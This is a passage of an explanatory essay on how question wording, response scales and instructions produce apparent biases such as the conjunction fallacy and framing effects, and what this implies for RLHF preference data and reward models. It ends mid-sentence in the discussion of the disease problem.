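# Elicitation artifacts that make human judgment look irrational, and their lessons for preference data

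## How an answer comes to be counted as irrational

Researchers who study human judgment mostly ask people questions and check their answers against a rule, such as a law of probability or the requirement that a person's choices be consistent with one another. Psychologists call the rule a norm and a systematic departure from it a bias. They have catalogued many biases since the early 1970s, with consequences outside psychology. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) objects that behavioural economists came to portray people as so persistently wrong that governments ought to steer them. AI developers, who train their models partly on human judgments, now face a similar choice about whether to defer to people's judgment, because some researchers propose giving less weight to answers they consider biased.

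A bias is a property of a judgment, but researchers observe only answers, such as a ticked box, a price, or a choice between two items. Some patterns in these answers come from how the researcher asked, or from the form the answer had to take, rather than from the judgment the researcher wanted to measure. These patterns are elicitation artifacts. A researcher who treats one as a bias will try to correct people who made no mistake.

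### From the question to the verdict

Survey researchers worked out a useful account of answering in the 1980s. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, a respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, applies them to reach a judgment, and selects a response. Other models cut the process into more or fewer stages, but most of them, as Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, point out, include understanding the question, finding or constructing an answer, and reporting it in the required format. For tracing a finding of bias, retrieval and judgment can count as one step, and the researcher's own contribution has to go in as another:

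1. The person interprets the question.
2. The person forms a judgment from whatever beliefs and memories come to mind.
3. The person translates the judgment into the response format, such as a rating, a price or a probability.
4. The researcher compares the answer with a norm.

In an invented example, a leaflet tells patients that a drug gives headaches to 5 in every 100 people who take it. A researcher asks Ana how likely she would be to get a headache from taking the drug, and the form offers six boxes: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. Ana ticks 20. The researcher treats 5 percent as the correct answer, and so records Ana as overestimating the risk by 15 percentage points.

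Perhaps Ana gets headaches anyway and counted those too, which fits the literal wording of the question. Perhaps her sister had a terrible time with the drug, and Ana thought of that instead of the leaflet. Perhaps she believes the figure of 5 percent, but ticking 0 felt like denying the risk, and the next box was 20. Or perhaps she has migraines, and her doctor has told her that one in five migraine sufferers gets a headache from this drug, in which case her answer is right and the researcher has checked it against the wrong number. Only the second explanation involves a bias. The data file holds the same entry in all four cases, so having a thousand more patients fill in the same form would not help to distinguish them, though changing the form might.

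### Wording, scales and instructions

Elicitation artifacts have three main sources. One is wording that the person reads differently from the researcher, often for good reason. Listeners work out what a speaker means from context and by assuming the speaker is being relevant and informative. Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and ordinary conversation depends on it. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, gives the example of asking whether a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week or within a year. By the laws of probability, "within a year" must be at least as likely, since a year includes its first week. A sensible person may still say "within a week", taking the question to mean next week versus the rest of the year, because otherwise there would be little point in asking it.

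Tourangeau and Rasinski observed this sort of inference in an experiment on an obscure bill before the US Congress. They asked respondents, "Do you favor or oppose passage of the Monetary Control Bill?" When neutral questions came before it, 12.5% were in favour. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before it, 27.5% were in favour, and fewer people said they didn't know. Scattering the same inflation questions through the questionnaire produced no such rise (8.8% were in favour). Respondents had apparently concluded from the neighbouring questions that the bill was meant to fight inflation. A follow-up on a different unfamiliar issue makes this explanation convincing, because the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was and respondents no longer had to infer it.

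Another source is the response scale, which can distort a person's view even when they understand the question, as Ana's six boxes did. Preset categories force people to round. People may also adjust an answer when reporting it so that it agrees with an earlier one or sounds respectable.

A participant can also misread the instructions, mistaking what the researcher wants, what will happen as a result of the answer, or how the payment works. The line between misread instructions and ambiguous wording isn't always sharp. Roughly, participants have misread the instructions if they missed the only defensible reading, as with a payment rule, rather than choosing one of several, as with an ambiguous word. Ana would be misreading the instructions if she lowered her answer because she thought the clinic would refuse the drug to anyone who ticked a high number.

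Noise is different from all of these. People who ignore the question, because they are confused or inattentive, answer at random, and their answers don't show how anyone interpreted it. Random errors often cancel out in a large sample, but not when the right answer lies near one end of the scale. If 90 patients write down the correct 5 percent and 10 write down a random number between 0 and 100, the average is about 9.5, and the group seems to overestimate the risk almost twofold although nobody in it has a biased belief.

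### When there may be no opinion to measure

The artifacts described so far hide a judgment that a better question could bring out, but some answers have no judgment behind them. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found only a weak correlation between people's answers to the same political questions months apart. A constructed preference falls between a hidden judgment and a non-attitude, because the person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as a partial signal, since it shows which considerations the person gives weight to, but they warn that it may not carry over to a new context.

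The distinction affects what a researcher should do next. The researcher can replace Ana's boxes with a blank line, and she will write 5 percent. But if someone never had a settled preference, no rewording will uncover one, and two fair wordings may produce different answers that are equally valid.

In practice the categories overlap. People are less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they are first asked about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. Survey researchers generally class such order effects as artifacts. Tourangeau and Rasinski sympathise with this view, but they point out that an earlier question sometimes leads people to apply a principle they had not noticed was relevant, and that the change can last. It would be odd to call a change of that kind a fault in the measurement.

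Finding an artifact doesn't rule out a bias. *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, notes that an observed difference between age groups may be real, may come from differences in how the groups answer, or may be an unknown mixture of the two. The same is true of a gap between answers and a norm. Suppose the norm is 5 percent, and a thousand patients average 20 percent on the form with boxes and 11 percent on a form with a blank line. The boxes then account for 9 of the 15 points of apparent error, and the other 6 may still turn out to be a bias.

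### The dispute over the norms

Gigerenzer argued for years with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose "heuristics and biases" programme had produced much of the catalogue, about how much of it survives this kind of scrutiny. Kahneman and Tversky held that people judge probabilities by mental shortcuts, which often serve them well but sometimes lead to severe errors. Their strongest claim was that these errors are as real as visual illusions, because they run in a predictable direction and occur even though most people follow the norm when a problem makes it obvious. Gigerenzer's strongest claim was that the programme worked backwards. He argued that it started with a convenient rule and filled in the story afterwards, whereas sound reasoning starts with the content of a problem and works out what its words mean. On this view, a norm that ignores content will count intelligent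 interpretation as a fallacy. Their best-known dispute was over the Linda problem, which asks whether it is more probable that a woman with an activist past is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller.

*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, concludes that Gigerenzer's complaint was modest: suitable norms may well exist, but Kahneman and Tversky's programme had assumed them dogmatically. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) had already stressed how much depends on each problem having exactly one correct answer. If a problem has several, departing from one of them is no longer evidence of error.

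Some of the best evidence on Gigerenzer's side concerns problems that combine a disease's frequency with a test's accuracy. If a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, how likely is someone with a positive result to be ill? Most people do badly at this, but counts make it easier. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of those test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 8 of 107 positives are ill, or about 7%. Gigerenzer reports that presenting such problems as counts roughly tripled the share of correct reasoning, to about half. That is a large effect, but it leaves about half the reasoning incorrect. It is also unclear whether the percentage version mismeasured anyone. Gigerenzer's own explanation is that counts require fewer steps of calculation, so the count version may simply be an easier problem. Kahneman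 and Tversky answered that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases. Gigerenzer agreed that they can, and said the task was to predict when they do.

### How preference data train a model

Developers of language models now collect human judgments on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators whom the developer pays or recruits typically see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Their recorded choices are preference data. The developer fits a reward model to these data, which predicts which outputs people prefer, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check, as with the better of two poems, and that people can usually tell which of two answers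 is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the hidden values that the model tries to recover. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β says how reliably annotators choose the output they value more. If r(A) is 2, r(B) is 1 and β is 1, annotators pick A 73% of the time. With β at 3 they pick it 95% of the time, and with β at 0 they toss a coin. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so developers commonly fix β at 1, and Lambert writes the formula without it. (Some researchers let β vary from answer to answer, in order to discount answers that they judge biased.)

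Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer the gap in reward from the annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the fitted gap is 1, and the model treats the 27 who picked B as noise. It assumes this noise is symmetric, so that an error of a given size is as likely to favour one output as the other. It also assumes that the chance of a "wrong" choice depends only on the gap in reward, and not on which output is longer, which one came first, or what the annotator took "better" to mean.

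Suppose output A is better than output B by a true gap of 1, B is longer, and β is 1. Some annotators toss a coin, while others read "more helpful" as "more detailed" and always pick the longer output.

| 100 annotators | Expected choices of A | Fitted gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| All judge quality | 73 | 1.00 |
| 20 toss a coin | 68 | 0.78 |
| 20 pick the longer output | 58 | 0.34 |
| 40 toss a coin | 64 | 0.57 |
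| 40 pick the longer output | 44 | −0.25 |

Annotators who choose at random can only shrink the gap between two outputs, but annotators who share an unintended reading of one word can reverse it. The reward model then scores the worse output higher. A count of 44 for A and 56 for B isn't enough to detect this, because careful annotators with a real but slight preference for B could produce the same count.

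Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related objection. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts can quite reasonably be treated as weakly preferring A, but models of this family do not distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, or from variation that depends on wording or presentation order. They argue that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Research on disagreement has mostly questioned the last assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), likewise starts from the premise that feedback is noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous. That description can fit an artifact without identifying it as one.

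All three sources of artifact have counterparts in annotation. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference had to favor one response. Developers also give annotators pages of instructions, and some annotators will misread them.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF does not meet the standards survey researchers set for themselves. They describe RLHF as partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may output. They find that, as survey research, it falls short on construct validity (whether a question measures the thing it names), population definition (whose views the sample represents), aggregation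 and interpretation. They focus on how developers select raters and what they instruct raters to value. Booth was blunter in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a reflection for CNTR, a Brown University research centre, writing that developers commonly screen raters for agreeable preferences, tell them what their preferences should mean, and then fit a model whose built-in assumptions may not preserve even those preferences.

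D'Alonzo and colleagues base their critique on OpenAI's public reports and documentation since 2017, so their evidence covers only what one company discloses, and a developer could be running better checks in private. Developers could also reply that they never wanted a survey. An annotator with a detailed rubric is more like an examiner marking scripts than a citizen giving an opinion, and telling examiners what "helpful" means is a sensible way to remove an artifact of wording. But answers collected this way are evidence of how well people apply the developer's definition, and much weaker evidence of what people prefer. The reply also doesn't justify filtering out disagreement, which D'Alonzo and colleagues describe as well, because disagreement is often the only visible sign that two annotators have read a word differently.

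## The Linda problem and the meanings of "probable" and "and"

The Linda problem is the best-known demonstration that people misjudge probabilities, and AI researchers have recently used items modelled on it to train reward models. In the original version, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told participants about Linda, a fictitious 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she majored in philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. The two that mattered most were that Linda is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

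A conjunction is a statement that two things are both true. By the conjunction rule, it can never be more probable than either of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Suppose that of 1,000 women who fit the description, 20 are bank tellers, 600 are active feminists and 15 are both. Those 15 are among the 20 bank tellers, and feminist bank tellers could not outnumber bank tellers whatever the figures were.

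Most people ranked the feminist bank teller higher anyway, including 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics and 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. When Tversky and Kahneman cut the list to the two critical statements and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, 85% chose the conjunction. The usual summary is that 80–90% of people break the rule.

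Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy and explained it by representativeness, a mental shortcut in which people judge probability by how well something fits a stereotype. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the fit. As evidence, they had other students rank the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and the average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the ranks for probability. This correlation doesn't settle the later dispute, because people who took "probable" to mean "fits what we know about her" would produce it without making any mistake.

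### Three readings that make the popular answer right

One such reading takes "probable" to mean plausible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that dictionaries list "plausible", "credible" and "believable" among the word's meanings, and that the German equivalent, *wahrscheinlich*, derives from a Latin word combining "true" and "similar". A story can become more plausible as it gains detail, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply to plausibility. They attribute this reading to pragmatic inference. On the mathematical reading, anyone could compare the two critical statements correctly without looking at Linda's description. Participants who assume the researcher described Linda for a reason will choose a meaning that makes the description relevant.

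People may also read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", much as a listener choosing between "within a week" and "within a year" takes the second to exclude the coming week. Under this reading, the invented example compares 15 feminist bank tellers with 5 who are not feminists, so the popular answer is correct.

The word "and" can also join two groups into a larger one. Someone who has invited "friends and colleagues" to a party has invited everyone in either group, not just the colleagues who are also friends. Read this way, "bank tellers and feminists" covers 605 of the 1,000 women, while "bank tellers" covers only 20. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) acknowledges that this union reading can't explain the original result, because the original sentence described one person as both a bank teller and a feminist. The union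 reading became important when researchers started asking about groups.

### Did people assume that the bank teller was not a feminist?

Tversky and Kahneman had considered this reading. They had 119 people rate each statement on a nine-point scale, reasoning that it makes sense to rate two statements separately even when one includes the other. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. They then reworded the bank-teller statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". With that wording, 57% of 75 participants rated the conjunction higher, and only 16% rated it lower. The new wording may itself have given participants a hint, since mentioning feminism raised ratings of the bank-teller statement even among people who never saw the conjunction.

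Tversky and Kahneman's study of doctors is harder to explain away. They gave 103 internists short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lungs, and had them rank possible symptoms by probability. The lists included an untypical symptom (partial paralysis) and the same symptom combined with a typical one (shortness of breath). On average, 91% of the answers ranked the combination above the untypical symptom alone. The instructions stated that a patient could have several of the symptoms. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had understood a single symptom, 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

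The evidence on Linda is more mixed. Hertwig and Gigerenzer review several attempts to block the "not a feminist" reading. In one, violations fell from 77% to 56%, in another they fell from 75% to 21%, and a third found no support for that reading. Dulany and Hilton instead asked participants afterwards what they had understood. Of 61 people, 32 had broken the rule, but only 16 of those said they had read "bank teller" literally, which would put the rate of true violations at 26%. That is probably too low, because people who have just given an answer may pick the interpretation that excuses it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate from such studies that 20–50% of participants read "bank teller" as excluding feminism.

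### What participants took "probability" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to find out how people understood the word "probability". Fifteen of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German and didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "percentage" or "frequency". Twelve of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase, whereas two of the three who had obeyed it gave at least one.

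The sample is tiny, and the coding is debatable. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", which Hertwig and Gigerenzer counted as non-mathematical, though someone looking for a simpler word for "probability" might also say it. Even without the nine "possibility" answers, only 7 of the remaining 30 were mathematical.

In their next experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested the explanation by asking some of the 90 participants to first rate how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. This gave the description a purpose. It also made "probable" unlikely to mean "typical", because a researcher would hardly ask the same question twice in a row. Violations fell from 88% to 59%. Among participants who thought aloud as they worked, violations fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why this drop was so much larger.

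Some of that improvement came from a stereotype, not from better reasoning about probability. In the think-aloud group that rated typicality first, 16 people ranked the feminist bank teller lowest, which conforms to the rule. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but seven chose that ranking because they thought nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

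### Asking "how many" instead of "how probable"

Changing the question to one about numbers of people has a much larger effect. Tversky and Kahneman discovered this themselves with a problem about heart attacks and age, where violations fell from 58% to 25%. They thought that mentioning a definite number of people helped participants see that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" worked because, unlike "probable", it has only mathematical meanings. (When they had 20 students paraphrase "frequency", 54 of the 55 answers were mathematical, and none of the 20 broke the rule.)

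They set the two explanations against each other by moving the cues around:

| What participants read | What they gave | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Ranking by probability | 88% (21 of 24) |
| 200 women like Linda, one of them drawn by chance | Estimated probability | 67% (16 of 24) |
| 200 women like Linda | Estimated number | 13% (3 of 23) |
| Linda, then 200 women who fit her description | Estimated number | 20% (5 of 25) |
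| Linda, then women who fit her description, with no total | Estimated number | 16% (4 of 25) |

Stating the total number of women made little difference when people estimated how many, and most people asked about probability still broke the conjunction rule when given the total. This counts against Tversky and Kahneman's explanation as they stated it. A broader version could still be right, because "how many of these women" can lead a reader to picture a group and its members even without a total. The "how many" question may be clearer than the probability question, or it may be easier, and the results in the table don't distinguish between these possibilities.

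The response format also matters. Participants in the original problem ranked statements, while those in the frequency versions wrote down numbers. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite studies in which writing numbers instead of ranking reduced violations by about 30 percentage points, whether the question was about probability or frequency. The violation rate usually differs by about 70 points between ranking Linda's probabilities and estimating frequencies, so by their figures the change in response format accounts for a little under half of the difference.

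### An experiment designed by both sides

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 with a harder test. They asked about numbers of women but used a between-subjects design, in which one group estimated how many were bank tellers and another estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group's average was higher. No participant saw both items, so nothing prompted them to check one against the other. Kahneman and Tversky considered this design the right way to study a mental shortcut.

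Hertwig suspected that participants were reading "and" as a union. He ran the test again in Munich, asking about 1,000 women. On average, his participants estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of those who saw the ambiguous "and" phrase, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

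Kahneman and Hertwig then ran experiments together in what they called an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed mainly about the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", in which the second verb makes readers unlikely to interpret "and" as a union. Hertwig predicted that the conjunction effect would disappear with this phrase, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

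In the first experiment, students in groups of about 108 estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one target item and how many fit a filler item, "high school teachers". Every phrase except "feminists who are bank tellers" received higher estimates than "bank tellers" alone. Kahneman had expected this effect for "and are", but he and Hertwig had both predicted that "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove it. A parallel story about James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, produced no effect with any phrase, even though "Republicans" had been chosen as an unlikely description of him. The collaborators suspected that the fillers had influenced the results, so Hertwig proposed a second experiment without them. In that experiment, the effect remained for "and" but disappeared for "and are" and "who are". Kahneman then proposed a third, in which about 40 students per group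 ranked six items, five of them fillers, before estimating numbers. The effect appeared for both "and" and "and are", with James as well as Linda.

| Average estimate out of 100 people like Linda | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
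| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3 | – | – |
| Feminists who are bank tellers | 27.6 | – | – |

Kahneman concluded that the first and third experiments refuted the union reading, since the unambiguous phrase produced the same results as the ambiguous one. The second experiment surprised him. He suggested that people who see a single item study its wording carefully, while people who also see a filler compare the two and rely on stereotypes. He admitted that he thought of this explanation only afterwards.

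Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had played a smaller part in those two experiments, but he drew attention to which estimates had moved. Between the second experiment and the third, the figure for "and are" barely changed, while the figure for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3. On this view the choice of fillers can create or remove the effect by shifting the baseline. He also distrusted between-subjects comparisons in general, citing the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who had used one to show that 9 is "larger" than 221. (People judging 9 on its own think of small numbers, and people judging 221 think of large ones.)

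Hertwig's point about the baseline holds for the third experiment, although its participants came from a different university, which may explain some of the fall. It doesn't hold for the first, where the estimate for "bank tellers" was roughly the same with the single filler as without fillers, but the estimate for "and are" nearly doubled, from 21.8 to 40.2. Kahneman seems to have the stronger argument about "and are". The second experiment still shows that "and" misleads some people, because only the ambiguous phrase produced an effect.

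Hertwig, Benz and Krauss later measured how many people the word "and" misleads, using a check that Kahneman had suggested. Their 59 participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists", then shaded the group they had in mind on a diagram of two overlapping circles. The 45 who shaded the overlap, as intended, had given an average estimate of 10, not significantly higher than the 7 that other participants gave for bank tellers. The 14 who shaded both circles had given an average of 59. Although they were only about a quarter of the participants, they raised the overall average to 22, three times the figure for bank tellers, and so made the whole group look biased.

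### Bets, and sentences with less room for misreading

If people break the conjunction rule only because they take "probable" to mean something else, they should stop when money depends on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 people which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, and 56% chose the conjunction. Hertwig and Gigerenzer see the drop from 89% as support for their view, but more than half still preferred a bet that could win only if the other one did too.

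A bet on dice rolls gave a similar result. Participants chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green to the start of that sequence. The longer sequence can win only if the shorter one does too, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that participants may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order, which would make the longer option about twice as likely to win (8.2% against 4.1%). But the instructions mentioned the sequence appearing on successive rolls, so these participants would have had to misread the rules. That is a weaker defence than a sensible reading of an ambiguous word.

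In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) used bets about future events and found the fallacy as common as when they asked about probability. One item compared a fall of at least 15% in the share of Texan teenagers who smoke with the same fall together with a rise in cigarette tax. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss objected that "and" can also suggest that one event causes the other. In a German version of the item, 64 of 80 people broke the conjunction rule, and 35 of those 64 said that wording such as "and then" or "and therefore" best matched what they had understood. Of the 16 who obeyed the rule, 14 chose the plain "and". A further experiment suggested that those who broke the rule had been estimating how probable the fall was if the tax rose. People asked for that estimate gave an average of 27%, and people asked how probable it was that the tax would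 rise and smoking would fall gave 26%.

Hertwig and his co-authors think people with a causal reading have reasonably answered a different question. *The conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Bonini and Osherson, 2004) had already argued that estimating the wrong quantity may be how people commit the fallacy. It is hard to choose between these positions using an isolated question about probability. A bet should make it easier, because someone who understands that both events must happen has no reason to ignore the chance that the tax stays the same.

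In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson explicitly told participants that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. They also listed the first event without the second as a separate option, which makes it hard to read the single statement as meaning that only the first event happens. Violations were still frequent. If any money bet on a conjunction counts as a violation, because it could have gone on the single event instead, the average rate was 76%. Hertwig and his co-authors use a milder test, whether participants bet significantly more on the conjunctions together than on the single event, and count violations in four cases out of ten.

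Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) tried to rule out all the misreadings at once. They asked which group would be the largest among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians: people with blond hair, people with blond hair and blue eyes, or people with blond hair who do not have blue eyes. The question avoids the word "probable", and the last option discourages people from reading "blond hair" as "blond hair but not blue eyes". Because hair and eyes belong to one person, reading "and" as a union makes little sense. Even so, 61% chose one of the two smaller groups. When Hertwig, Benz and Krauss had 76 German speakers estimate the size of each group instead of choosing the largest, only 17% broke the conjunction rule. They did not claim that this overturned the earlier result, but suggested that choosing or ranking implies that the options are separate. It is just as possible that writing the numbers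 side by side lets people catch a mistake they would otherwise have made.

Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, then ran two experiments using Hertwig, Benz and Krauss's procedure for checking how people understood "and". Their results contradicted the earlier ones, and they rejected the claim that ambiguity in the word makes the answers reasonable. A later review chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, concludes that the original rates were "somewhat inflated" but that the fallacy can still affect more than half of judgments, given careful wording and a suitable scenario. Researchers pick scenarios in which the added detail fits the evidence well, so the figure is not an estimate of how often people make this mistake in daily life.

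### Noise in memory

Fintan Costello has proposed an explanation that doesn't rely on wording or stereotypes. He argues that people estimate probabilities by counting examples in memory, following the laws of probability, but sometimes misread an example. If they have a chance d of miscounting each example, their average estimate for an event with true probability P is P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d, because they miss some real examples and count some false ones.

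Suppose the true probabilities are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller", and d is 10%. The average estimates are then 14% and 13.2%, so close that someone who draws 100 memories for each will rank them in the wrong order about 40% of the time. People may misread conjunctions more often, because there are two things to get wrong. If d is 15% for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 17.8%, and the wrong order comes up about three-quarters of the time. On this account, the judgment really is wrong, but the person's method of reasoning is sound.

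On the noise account, errors should be most common when the added detail is nearly certain, because the two probabilities are then almost equal. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) tested this by describing a person with a degree in violin performance and asking participants which of three statements was most probable: that the person is an expert mountaineer, is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or is an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, so noise should have favoured that option, but 83% of the wrong answers were the option with music lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person can ski, and 21% that the person has a driving licence.

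This is good evidence against noise as the main cause. People seem to respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, much as Tversky and Kahneman proposed. But it does not rule out the plausibility reading, because music lessons also fit a story about a violinist better than an umbrella does.

### How much of the effect wording explains

Wording accounts for somewhere between a fifth and a little under half of the original Linda effect, and evidence from both sides of the debate points to similar estimates. When people rank the options by probability, about 87% violate the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman's clarified wording and their bet brought this down to 56–57%, a fall of about 30 points. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute a fall of 30 to 40 points to the word "frequency" once the response format is held constant. That may be too high, since a later study by Steven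 Sloman and colleagues still found violations in 70% of people who ranked frequencies with an unambiguous "who" phrase. Having people write numbers instead of ranking removes about as much of the effect again, though it is unclear whether this corrects a distortion or helps people notice an error. Even when people estimate numbers from a clear question, usually between 13% and 33% of them break the rule.

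People's responses when a researcher points out the problem suggest that some interpreted the question differently and others made a reasoning error. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students accepted the conjunction rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of 24 doctors, confronted with their own rankings of symptoms, offered no such defence, and most seemed dismayed to have made such an elementary mistake.

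## The disease problem and what "200 people will be saved" tells a reader

Two years before the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman published a result about choices. They asked participants to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. They described the outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths.

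| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Either choice is defensible on its own. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so a cautious person can take the sure option and a bolder one can take the gamble. But the two groups chose differently even though they apparently faced the same two programmes, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive. This seems to violate description invariance, which requires that equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of people would take the sure option in the gain version and refuse it in the loss version.

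Psychologists call this pattern risky-choice framing. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, in which people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people tend to prefer the sure rescue. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they tend to prefer the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths.

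The result is solid. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a summary from an open-science education group, describes a replication project that ran this problem in 36 labs with more than 6,000 participants, and it ranks framing effects among the most replicable in psychology. But researchers dispute whether the two groups really read about the same programmes.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel thinks many of them did not. His paper *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015) calls the usual argument for equivalence "proof by arithmetic" because it subtracts 200 from 600 and assumes every number is exact. In ordinary language, a number often sets a minimum. If families with two children qualify for a benefit, a family with three qualifies too. The sure option encourages this reading because it leaves out what happens to everyone else, whereas the gamble accounts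 for all 600 people under either outcome.

Under the lower-bound reading, "200 people will be saved" means that somewhere between 200 and 600 survive, and "400 people will die" means that somewhere between 0 and 200 survive. The gamble still averages 200 survivors in both versions. A reader who considers every number in the range equally likely would therefore expect these results:

| Version | Survivors under the sure option | Survivors under the gamble | Better on average |
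|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 200 | Sure option |
| Loss | 100 | 200 | Gamble |

A smaller adjustment to the numbers is enough. Someone who allows for just 20 more people than the stated number expects the sure option to leave 220 survivors in the gain version and 180 in the loss version. The popular choices are still the best ones, so they aren't inconsistent.

In 2014, Mandel tested this by having 147 participants choose between programmes for 600 people in a war-torn region, then say whether they had read the number in the sure option as "at least", "exactly" or "at most". Among those given the usual wording, 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who said "at least". Given how each person had read both options, 76% had chosen the better one.

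Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) objected that people who have just made a choice may report whichever reading makes that choice look sensible, as Yeo recounts in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, a medical ethics paper. The same worry applied to asking people afterwards what they had understood by "bank teller", but it is more serious here because justifying a choice after the fact could by itself produce Mandel's pattern. Suppose 100 people see each version and all of them read the numbers as exact. In the gain version 70 take the sure option, and in the loss version 70 take the gamble. In each group, 40 of those 70 later say "at least" to justify their choice. The other 60 people in each group say "exactly", and split evenly between the sure option and the gamble. The framing effect would then appear only among people who said "at least", even though they too had read the numbers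 as exact.

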